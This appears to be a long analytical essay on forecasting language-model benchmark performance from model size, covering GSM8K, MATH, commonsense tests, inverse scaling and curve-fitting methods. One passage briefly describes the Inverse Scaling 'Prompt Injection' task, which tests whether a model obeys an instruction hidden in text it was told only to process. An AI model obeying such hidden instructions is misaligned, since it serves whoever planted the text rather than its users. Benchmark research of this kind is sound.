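By 2025, even very small models had passed the mark. Gemma 3 1B scored 48.0%, although it is smaller than the GPT-2 model that scored 6.9%. It trained on 2 trillion tokens and learned from a larger teacher model. The problems had also been public for four years, so some of the gain may come from memorization. Minerva's result did not involve reinforcement learning, which came into wide use later. OpenAI lists reinforcement learning among the reasons for GPT-6 Astra's scores on much harder mathematics.

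### 80% on GSM8K

The second forecast concerns easier problems. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. They didn't measure human performance, but wrote that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem.

"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" reports results for GPT-3 models of several sizes fine-tuned on GSM8K. It extends the log-linear trend to an 80% solve rate at 10¹⁶ parameters, which it describes as a naive extrapolation. The 6B model solved 20.6% of the problems, so if the trend line passes close to that score, it rises by about 9.5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size.

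The same paper described a cheaper route, a second model called a verifier:

1. Fine-tune a model on the training problems.
2. Have it write 100 solutions to each training problem, and label each solution by whether its final answer is right.
3. Train the verifier to predict those labels.
4. On a test problem, generate 100 new solutions and submit the one the verifier scores highest.

A 6B model with a 6B verifier did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175B model, so Cobbe and colleagues estimated that the verifier helped about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. Written steps helped the small model even more. When the researchers trained it to give only the answer, its score dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%. They presented the huge model size in their forecast as a reason to look for methods that scale better, such as the verifier.

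Within a year, PaLM's results showed a different trend. Lewkowycz and colleagues list its scores as 4.1% at 8B parameters, 33.0% at 62B and 56.5% at 540B, with worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. That is a gain of 29 points for each tenfold increase in model size. A straight line through these results reaches 80% at about 3.4 trillion parameters, about 3,000 times fewer than the forecast. Minerva 540B with voting reached 78.5%.

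By late 2023 many models had passed it. Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *TinyGSM*, list OpenAI's GPT-4 at 97.0%, along with several open models based on Meta's Llama 2. Two projects, MetaMath and ToRA, had trained models in three of the same sizes on additional mathematics problems, and ToRA's models wrote code to do the calculations:

| GSM8K score (%) | 7B | 13B | 70B | Gain from 7B to 70B |
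|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 14.6 | 28.7 | 56.8 | 42.2 |
| MetaMath | 66.5 | 72.3 | 82.3 | 15.8 |
| ToRA | 72.6 | 75.8 | 84.3 | 11.7 |

Better training made the curve flatter here but steeper on MATH. Both results fit an S-curve, because Minerva's training raised models' scores from near the bottom of the range, while the extra training for Llama 2 moved the small models' scores closer to the top.

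Liu and colleagues then tried to pass 80% on GSM8K with a very small model. They used GPT-3.5 to generate 12.3 million problems similar to those in the benchmark's training set, each with a solution in Python, at a cost of about $3,600. Training on these problems raised Microsoft's 1.3B Phi-1.5 model from 44.6% to 68.2%. With a 1.3B verifier choosing among 48 attempts, it reached 81.5%, compared with 77.4% for GPT-3.5. The two models together have 2.6 billion parameters, and the forecast was almost four million times that number. Even a model with 125 million parameters reached 63.1% without a verifier.

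The TinyGSM system is specialised. A stronger model wrote its practice material, using variations on GSM8K's training questions. Its verifier was trained directly on those questions, and a Python interpreter did the arithmetic (though Cobbe and colleagues' models also had a calculator). TinyGSM shows that answering GSM8K's questions doesn't require a large model, but it leaves open whether anyone could have built such a system without large models.

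Liu and colleagues found that enlarging the verifier helped more than enlarging the model that writes the solutions. Cobbe and colleagues had found the opposite with GPT-3. The two teams used different models and data, so neither result settles where extra parameters help most.

### Human-level common sense

A third set of forecasts is harder to score. Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested six sizes of DeepMind's Gopher family, from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, on four multiple-choice benchmarks. (The lead author is not the Li of OVO-S-Bench.) HellaSwag asks for the right ending to a short story, PIQA for the better way to do a household task, WinoGrande for the thing a pronoun refers to, and Social IQa for how people would feel or act. The models had no training on these tasks and saw no examples.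 The researchers fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of size and extended it to the human score:

| Benchmark | Chance (%) | Gopher 280B (%) | People (%) | Forecast size for human level | Fine-tuned 11B model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 79.1 | 95 | 1.4 trillion | 93.9 |
| PIQA | 50 | 80.5 | 95 | 102 trillion | 90.1 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 71.1 | 94 | Over 2,000 trillion | 91.3 |
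| Social IQa | 33 | 50.2 | 84 | Over 10¹⁸ | 83.2 |

The last column is for UNICORN, a model that other researchers had trained on six commonsense datasets. It scored within one to five points of people on all four benchmarks, with 25 times fewer parameters than Gopher. So when the forecast appeared, UNICORN had already almost closed the gap that was predicted to require hundreds of trillions of parameters.

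That doesn't refute the forecast, which is about models without task training. The researchers excluded such training because a fine-tuned model may learn patterns specific to one test along with any common sense. The concern was reasonable, since Gopher picked the right ending on HellaSwag 57.0% of the time when it saw only the endings, and larger models were better at this kind of guessing.

Still, these estimates depend heavily on which models are included in the fit and whether the prompt contains examples. On HellaSwag, the gains had slowed by the top of the range, and a line through only the two largest models reaches the human score at about 120 trillion parameters instead of 1.4 trillion. The pessimistic forecasts of the required size were, if anything, too low here. On Social IQa, a least-squares fit to the published scores gives roughly 10²⁷ parameters, well beyond the stated minimum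 of 10¹⁸. With 64 examples in the prompt, the largest model scored 57.5% instead of 50.2%, and the same fit gives around 10¹⁷.

The researchers found that results were similarly sensitive to wording and scoring, which could change a result by up to 19 points. They concluded that increasing model size alone was unlikely to achieve human-level performance soon, and suggested training with images or physical experience instead. As with MATH, that conclusion is much easier to defend than the parameter counts.

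### Scores that fell, then rose

On some tasks, performance fell as models grew. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest to find such tasks. They received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11, after checking them on private models that contestants couldn't have tuned their tasks to. The largest model in the contest had 280B parameters. People found the tasks easy, and crowd workers agreed with the answer keys on at least 98% of the examples sampled from each task.

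The winning tasks seem to fail for four different reasons:

- **Memory overrides the instruction.** In Memo Trap, the model has to end a famous quotation with a different word, and larger models more often give the original.
- **The model imitates bad reasoning in its training data.** Modus Tollens tests a rule of logic that people often get wrong in writing.
- **An easier task distracts from the real one.** In NeQA, the contestants added "not" to ordinary questions.
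- **The examples in the prompt mislead.** In Hindsight Neglect, every example bet that was wise also happened to win, so a model may learn to judge bets by their outcome.

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the same 11 tasks on PaLM models with 1B, 8B, 62B and 540B parameters. The largest was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. On six tasks, scores fell and then rose again by 540B. Scores improved throughout on one task and kept getting worse on the other four.

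Wei and colleagues explain the fall in accuracy at medium sizes by proposing that each task contains a distractor, a second task that a model can do instead of the intended one. In NeQA, the distractor is answering the original question without the added "not". A small model can't answer either version, so it guesses. A medium-sized model answers the original question correctly but ignores the "not", so it is wrong more often than if it had guessed. A large model takes the "not" into account and answers correctly. On this account, accuracy falls in the middle because models get better at the wrong task first. Wei and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they point out that measuring the distractor separately would be an imperfect test, since the two tasks may affect each other.

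The four tasks that didn't recover were Redefine, Prompt Injection, Pattern Match Suppression and Into the Unknown. In Redefine, the prompt redefines a familiar symbol, such as setting π to 462. Prompt Injection tests whether a model obeys an instruction hidden in text that it was told only to process. Pattern Match Suppression requires the model to break a repeating pattern, and Into the Unknown requires it to choose which of two facts would help answer a question.

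Adding one worked example to the prompt made scores on three of these tasks turn upwards at the largest model size and made scores on Redefine flat. With written reasoning as well, scores on Into the Unknown and Pattern Match Suppression rose steadily with size. Redefine scores also rose with size, but mainly because the small models did worse than before.

The recoveries were often modest. On Modus Tollens and Resisting Correction, the 540B model did little or no better than the smallest one, and on NeQA even the best model was close to chance. With only four model sizes, each upturn also rests on just one or two models. McKenzie and colleagues found the opposite reversal on Prompt Injection, where performance first improved with scale and then got worse. The direction of a trend up to 280B, whether downward or upward, was therefore a poor guide to performance at 540B.

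### H-Test and the jump nobody could explain

Lee and Lim (2024), in *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*, found that scores on their H-Test stayed flat as model size increased, at the sizes where many comparisons stop. The test has ten tasks about how words look or sound. A model reads 50 labelled examples and has to work out the rule that separates group A from group B, such as whether the words rhyme or whether the sentence begins with a vowel. Guessing scores 50%, and human participants, who also got no explanation, scored 100%.

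Llama 2 scored 49.2% with 13 billion parameters and 44.8% with 70 billion. More examples didn't help other text-only models, and written reasoning usually lowered their scores. Lee and Lim argued that these properties of language are a blind spot for models that learn only from text, and that larger models of the same kind would still have it.

Claude 3 Opus scored 76.2%, compared with 62.2% for Claude 2, and GPT-4o scored 75.0%, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3.5. An early run of GPT-4 had scored above 80%, but the researchers couldn't reproduce that score a few weeks later and used GPT-4o instead.

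They looked for the cause and didn't find it. To test whether data was the cause, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,000 examples of each task, which brought no significant improvement. The newer models had also trained on images, so they compared an open 34B text model with a version that could take images. The text model scored 30.7% and the image version 54.9%, but they attributed the difference to the second model following instructions better. They also planned to test mixtures of experts but gave up because the open models they chose failed to understand the task in more than 70% of cases.

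That last difficulty may explain part of the flat curve. The ten tasks have 2,000 questions in total, so Llama 2 70B's 44.8% is almost five standard errors below chance. The 34B text model scored 4% on palindromes, where chance is 50%. An inability to see spelling can't explain a score that low. More likely, the model often failed to give a valid label or was strongly biased towards the wrong one. If the same happened with Llama 2, the comparison between 13B and 70B is weak evidence about whether either model could recognise a rhyme.

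Size may explain the jump. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published parameter counts, and Lee and Lim allow that a large enough model might solve the test. But if Erdil's rough estimate of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o is right, it is only about three times as large as Llama 2 70B, so something else probably changed as well. Lee and Lim's narrower claim, that going from 13B to 70B didn't help Llama 2, still stands. Their wider claim, that language models have a blind spot here, was already doubtful by the end of their paper, at least for models that also learn from images.

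### A forecast that held up

Some forecasts made by extending a curve were right. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden (2020) took published scores for eight sizes of GPT-3 on 11 categories of benchmark, including translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic, and rescaled each score so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best possible result.

Finnveden plotted the scores against loss instead of model size because all the GPT-3 models had trained on 300 billion tokens. By the standards of the time, that was inefficiently many for the small models, so a plot against size would have misjudged the performance achievable with a given amount of compute. Finnveden then used an earlier scaling law to link each level of loss to a combination of model size and data.

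Finnveden fitted both straight lines and S-curves because there were too few points to tell where the curves would bend. The S-curves seemed the better central guess, though they seemed more likely to be too low than too high. The straight lines seemed likely to be too optimistic above about 90%.

A little over a year later, Finnveden tested the trends in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) by adding PaLM's scores without refitting the curves. The average was on the S-curve trend, as were common sense and reading. SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, was above the trend, and three other categories were below it.

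Finnveden gave three reasons not to draw strong conclusions from this. The average weights every category equally, which is arbitrary. PaLM's developers had improved their methods since GPT-3, so a model that only matched the trend had arguably underperformed. The Chinchilla paper had also just replaced the scaling law used for the horizontal axis.

This forecast was also easier to make than the ones about mathematics. PaLM was trained in a similar way to GPT-3 with about eight times as much compute, whereas the MATH forecast extrapolated across 26 tenfold increases in model size. On most of Finnveden's benchmarks, models already scored well above chance, so they were past the flat part of the curve.

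On ANLI, a benchmark of questions people wrote specifically to fool language models, only the largest GPT-3 model had begun to improve. Finnveden fitted neither a line nor an S-curve to the ANLI results. PaLM later made large gains on the benchmark.

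## What mid-scale results alone can establish

Researchers who test open models up to about 70B can draw conclusions of very different strength from the same flat curve. From weakest to strongest, with the evidence each one needs, they are:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| These models, at these sizes, trail people | A human baseline under matching conditions, and enough questions |
| Size had little effect in this range | A slope whose interval excludes any gain that would matter |
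| The same holds in other families | The same sweep on models from other developers |
| Larger models of the same recipe would also fail | Correct predictions for larger models left out of the fit, and scores clear of the floor |
| No practical size would suffice | The same evidence for any recipe developers might use, and a stated limit on what is practical |
| The cause isn't capacity | A change other than size that closes the gap, with no further benefit from size afterwards |

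A careful mid-scale study can support the claims about its own models, their size range and other model families. The remaining claims are about models the researchers didn't run or causes they didn't vary.

The last two claims are also less closely related than they seem. If a task needed 10²⁰ parameters, no model of practical size could do it, and the reason would be lack of capacity.

Chen and colleagues word their claims carefully in their study of judging and authoring. They write that authoring "does not catch up over the scale range tested", which was 3B to 72B, and they give intervals at each size. They also list the claims that failed. Models lost some accuracy when trained by reinforcement learning with model-written answer keys as rewards, and this loss had seemed to follow a steady trend with model size. They withdrew the claim of a trend after adding a 72B model.

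### The argument from a plateau

In OVO-S-Bench, Li and colleagues conclude that the map-building bottleneck "is not a capacity problem and will not close from scaling alone". They don't set the argument out in steps, but it needs something like these:

1. Map-building scores barely rose from the middle sizes to the largest.
2. The range of sizes was wide enough to reveal a real benefit.
3. The models had matching training, so nothing hid the effect of size.
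4. Scores were far enough above guessing for improvement to show.
5. The questions and the scoring measure map-building well.
6. The curve would continue in the same way at larger sizes.
7. Therefore, larger models would not close the gap.
8. If capacity were the problem, the larger models would have done better.
9. Therefore, capacity is not the problem.

The mid-scale results are evidence against a steady trend that would close the gap at a model size someone could build. InternVL-3.5's scores barely changed over a 60-fold range of sizes. Averaged over the three families, the gain from 4B upward is about 2.1 points per tenfold increase in size, and if the errors in the three families are independent, the upper end of the 95% interval is about 4.5 points. The largest models score about 35 points below people who watched the video once, so even at 4.5 points per tenfold increase, closing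 the gap would take almost eight more tenfold increases.

32 of the 38 systems also scored lowest on map-building, so the weakness isn't limited to three families. Video length doesn't fully explain it either. The evidence for a typical map-building question lasts 279 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for a perception question, but within each level, accuracy had almost no correlation with the length of the evidence.

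The other premises are less well supported. The models covered a wide range of total parameters, but the largest are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. InternVL-3.5's largest model uses 28 billion parameters per token, only seven times as many as the 4B model. The corresponding factor is 5.5 for Qwen3-VL and about 4 for Qwen3.5. If map-building depends mainly on computation per token, these ranges were narrow.

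Li and colleagues also did not match training across model sizes, because they used the models as their developers released them. Any distillation into the smaller models would have flattened the curves.

The premise about guessing does not hold for map-matching. It may not hold anywhere on InternVL-3.5's map-building curve either, since the 38B model did almost as well with a single frame.

The scoring is adequate for ranking models, but it can miss partial progress. In a pilot with 200 questions, Li and colleagues asked for free-text answers instead of letter choices. Strict accuracy fell by 10.5 points, and 20% of the answers were partly correct. A larger model could draw a less distorted map of a building and still choose the wrong letter.

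Extrapolating from mid-scale results also assumes that the curve continues as before. Caballero, who works on formulas for scaling curves that change direction, points out in a forum comment that data from before a sufficiently sharp break can't show when the break will come. For example, scores on several Inverse Scaling tasks changed direction only at the largest model sizes.

Even if scores don't change with model size, limited capacity could still be part of the cause of the gap, because a model may lack both capacity and something else, such as adequate training. On OSWorld-Pro's unfamiliar desktops, size seems to have helped little until the training improved.

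The data support a narrower conclusion than "not a capacity problem". From 4B to 397B total parameters, with reasoning off, larger models in three open families scored at most a few points higher on map-building, and a straight line through these results doesn't reach the human score at any practical size.

### A straight line or an S-curve

Suppose people score 90% on a benchmark with free-form answers, where guessing scores about zero. Three models from one family score 10% at 3B parameters, 14% at 10B and 19% at 30B. How large would a model have to be to match people?

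On a straight line, the gain is 9 points per tenfold increase in size:

(90 − 19) / 9 ≈ 7.9 tenfold increases beyond 30B

For an S-curve between 0% and 100%, we use the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which turns the curve into a straight line. The three scores become −2.20, −1.82 and −1.45, so the gain is 0.75 per tenfold increase. The human score becomes 2.20:

(2.20 + 1.45) / 0.75 ≈ 4.9 tenfold increases beyond 30B

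The line gives about 2 × 10¹⁸ parameters and the S-curve about 2 × 10¹⁵, a thousandfold difference, although both pass through the same two end points and close to the middle one. At 10B parameters, the line gives 14.7% and the S-curve 14.1%. Telling these apart would take more than 10,000 questions, even if we knew the end points exactly.

The curves separate at larger sizes, predicting 28% and 33% at 300 billion parameters, and 37% and 51% at 3 trillion. Most researchers can't run models that large, and the model family may not include any.

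Sampling error makes both answers much less certain. These are the 95% ranges for the number of tenfold increases needed, calculated from the two end scores without pairing the answers:

| Questions | Straight line | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.2 to 35 | 2.6 to 23 |
| 500 | 5.1 to 16 | 3.1 to 10 |
| 2,000 | 6.2 to 11 | 3.8 to 6.6 |

With 200 questions, the lowest S-curve estimate is about 11 trillion parameters, roughly four times the size of Kimi K3. The highest straight-line estimate is 35 tenfold increases in model size, which has no physical meaning. Both estimates are compatible with the same three scores.

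These ranges also assume that we have chosen the right curve. Our S-curve has a ceiling of 100%, but three points near the floor are almost no help in estimating the real ceiling. If the ceiling were 80%, because some answer keys are wrong or the models can't do some of the questions, no model of any size would reach 90%. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* hypothesizes that no simple type of curve fits every task, and Lourie and colleagues' results also suggest this.

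### What makes a mid-scale study stronger

An easy improvement is to leave the largest model out of the fit and predict its score before looking at it. In the invented example, a line through the 3B and 10B scores predicts 17.7% at 30B, and an S-curve predicts 18.7%. The actual score is 19%, with a standard error of 1.8 points on 500 questions, so both predictions are within one standard error. This is a weak test because 30B is only three times 10B. A held-out model ten or more times larger than the others would be more informative.

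Such predictions can work when researchers control the training. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small models and used them to predict larger models' accuracy on each task by first predicting their loss on that task. The predictions were within 2 points on four tasks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, and the average error over all tasks was 4 points. Passing a test like this gives some reason to trust a sweep's predictions for the next size up, though not for sizes thousands of times larger.

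Reporting the slope with its interval shows which trends the data exclude. If 10 trillion parameters is the practical limit, matching people on the invented benchmark would require scores to rise 71 points from the 30B model's level over 2.5 tenfold increases in size, or about 28 points per increase. With 500 questions, the measured slope is 9 ± 4.3 points per tenfold increase, which rules out a straight line that steep. It doesn't rule out faster progress at larger sizes, and the S-curve through the same scores reaches 61% at 10 trillion.

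A single frontier model's score can show whether an existing model matches people, but not how much size matters. If a closed model matches people, then a model that good is practical to build and sell, even if its size is secret. If the closed model fails too, the best available model isn't good enough yet. On map-building, Li and colleagues found that closed models led open ones by only 4.1 points, so they had good grounds for saying that no system they tested was close to people.

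Researchers can separate the effects of size and post-training by varying both in one experiment. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports that more capable models make worse forecasts in certain situations. A correlation across model families can't identify the cause, so the researchers compared Llama 3.1 at 70B and 405B, each before and after instruction tuning. Comparing the two sizes at the same stage shows the effect of size, and comparing the two stages at the same size shows that of post-training. Someone who can't run a 405B model could use the same design with a smaller pair.

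The sweep is worth rerunning with reasoning mode on because it's hard to predict whether reasoning will narrow the gap or widen it. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning closed a gap that model size had barely changed. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, most runs used minimal reasoning, but in a subset with reasoning on, the negative correlation between capability and forecasting performance strengthened from −0.42 to −0.56.

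Papers that test language models often omit details of how and when the models were tested. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined thousands of these papers. Only 21.2% of the full texts about reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on, and only 18.4% of all full texts gave the date of the tests. It also estimates that 52.5% of abstracts present their findings as being about "AI" in general instead of the models tested.

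Gringras and Salahshoor compared the tested models with the best ones available at the time, using Epoch AI's general index. The index uses the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale without using dates or training compute. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. For the 746 papers with a stated test date and a model on the index, the median was 3.5 points. Those papers may have used better models, or the estimated dates for the others may have inflated the larger figure. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any tests, so they can't say how many conclusions a newer model would overturn. They propose a 13-item checklist for reporting which model a paper tested and how.

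A claim that no practical model size would be enough especially needs a date, because training improvements keep raising what a model of a given size can do. Raffel, in *When will language models be good enough?*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved roughly every eight months. Under the S-curve in the invented example, the model would need about 76,000 times as many parameters, and so about 76,000 times as much compute on the same data. At the estimated rate, 16 halvings would make up that difference in about 11 years, even if nobody spent more on training. The estimate is an average and won't hold for every task, but a gap that looks impossible to close by size may close in a matter of years as training improves.

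### Laws fitted across many public models

Researchers who can't run large models can still use the published scores of hundreds of others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, start from the problem that most open families have only three to five sizes, too few for a reliable curve. They pooled 77 base models from 21 families instead. The method has three steps:

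1. Collect the models' scores on standard benchmarks and reduce them to a few underlying skills. Three skills accounted for about 97% of the variation between models, and the first alone for nearly 80%.
2. Relate skill to training compute within each family.
3. Fit an S-curve from skill to the score on a new benchmark, using all the families together.

In simplified form, with f standing for the family,

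skill = θ_f × log(compute) + ν_f

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + β × skill)))

Model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into skill, so each has its own θ and ν. All families share α and β, which relate skill to score.

Ruan and colleagues' main test fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. The test used four tasks on which earlier researchers had seen abilities appear suddenly in large models. The curves often predicted where scores would start to rise sharply, even when the models in the fit did only slightly better than guessing. Predictions from compute alone were much worse. The researchers also registered their predictions in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions held up well on the tasks thought to be unpredictable.

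The method also takes little compute. Twelve well-chosen models gave predictions about as good as those from all 47, and one of the recommended sets has only eight models, none larger than 7B parameters.

This test answers a different question from a size sweep. Predicting a model's score on the new benchmark requires its scores on the standard ones, so the model must already exist. If scores follow general skill, better models will probably do better on the new benchmark, but the curve doesn't show how large they will be. Flat scores across 20 families, despite rising general skill, would be much stronger evidence of a distinctive weakness than a flat curve against size in one family. Running this test on map-building would be very informative.

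Ruan and colleagues note that their approach doesn't account for leaked test questions or for differences in efficiency between models of the same family. They also mostly used simple prompts, so their curves may not apply to models that reason at length.

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, extend the idea to models that don't exist yet. They write each skill as

skill = a_f + b₁ log(size) + b₂ log(tokens) + b₃ log(size) × log(tokens)

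Only the parameter a_f differs between families, and one small model from a family is enough to estimate it. The other parameters are estimated from all the families together. On 12 common benchmarks, this method predicted the scores of larger models about as well as the alternatives or better. Reasoning skill depended mainly on model size, while knowledge depended on both size and training data.

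The method relies on a strong assumption, that size improves a given skill at the same rate in every family. It therefore can't help a researcher with a flat curve in one family who wants to know whether this is true. Maia Polo and colleagues also warn that the more flexible version of their method is not guaranteed to work for models very different from those used to fit it. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) keeps the shared rate but adds prediction intervals for untested models. An interval would at least show readers when a forecast for a 400B model is too vague to use.

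### Small versions of frontier models

Frontier developers could make size comparisons easier by releasing smaller models trained like their largest ones. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that governments require this. Within one to three months of deploying a frontier model, a laboratory would have to publish the weights of an "analog" with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters. The laboratory would train the analog with the same data and objectives and a closely matching architecture, then distil the frontier model into it.

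For a frontier model the size of Kimi K3, the analog would have between 14 and 140 billion parameters, and a single server could handle most of that range. The fixed ratio would also let readers roughly estimate the effect of size without knowing the frontier model's parameter count. The frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of the analog, or 1.3 to 2.3 tenfold increases. If it scored 20 points higher than the analog on a benchmark, the gain would be between 9 and 15 points per tenfold increase in size.

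Distillation would spoil this calculation by raising the small model's score. Two or three small models that went through the same training without distillation would be better for a size comparison. Upadhyay and colleagues designed their proposal for a different purpose. They want outsiders to be able to develop safety methods on the analog and transfer them to the full model, and most of their evidence is about such transfers.

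They estimate that an 8B analog would cost about $93,000, including $70,000 for 5,700 GPU-hours of initial training. This looks far too low if the analog has to be trained on all the frontier model's data. At a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per GPU, those GPU-hours would train a dense 8B model on about 170 billion tokens. The Qwen3 models were trained on 36 trillion, about 200 times as many, so initial training on that much data would cost around $15 million. A frontier laboratory could afford that, but it is a much larger request than the paper suggests.
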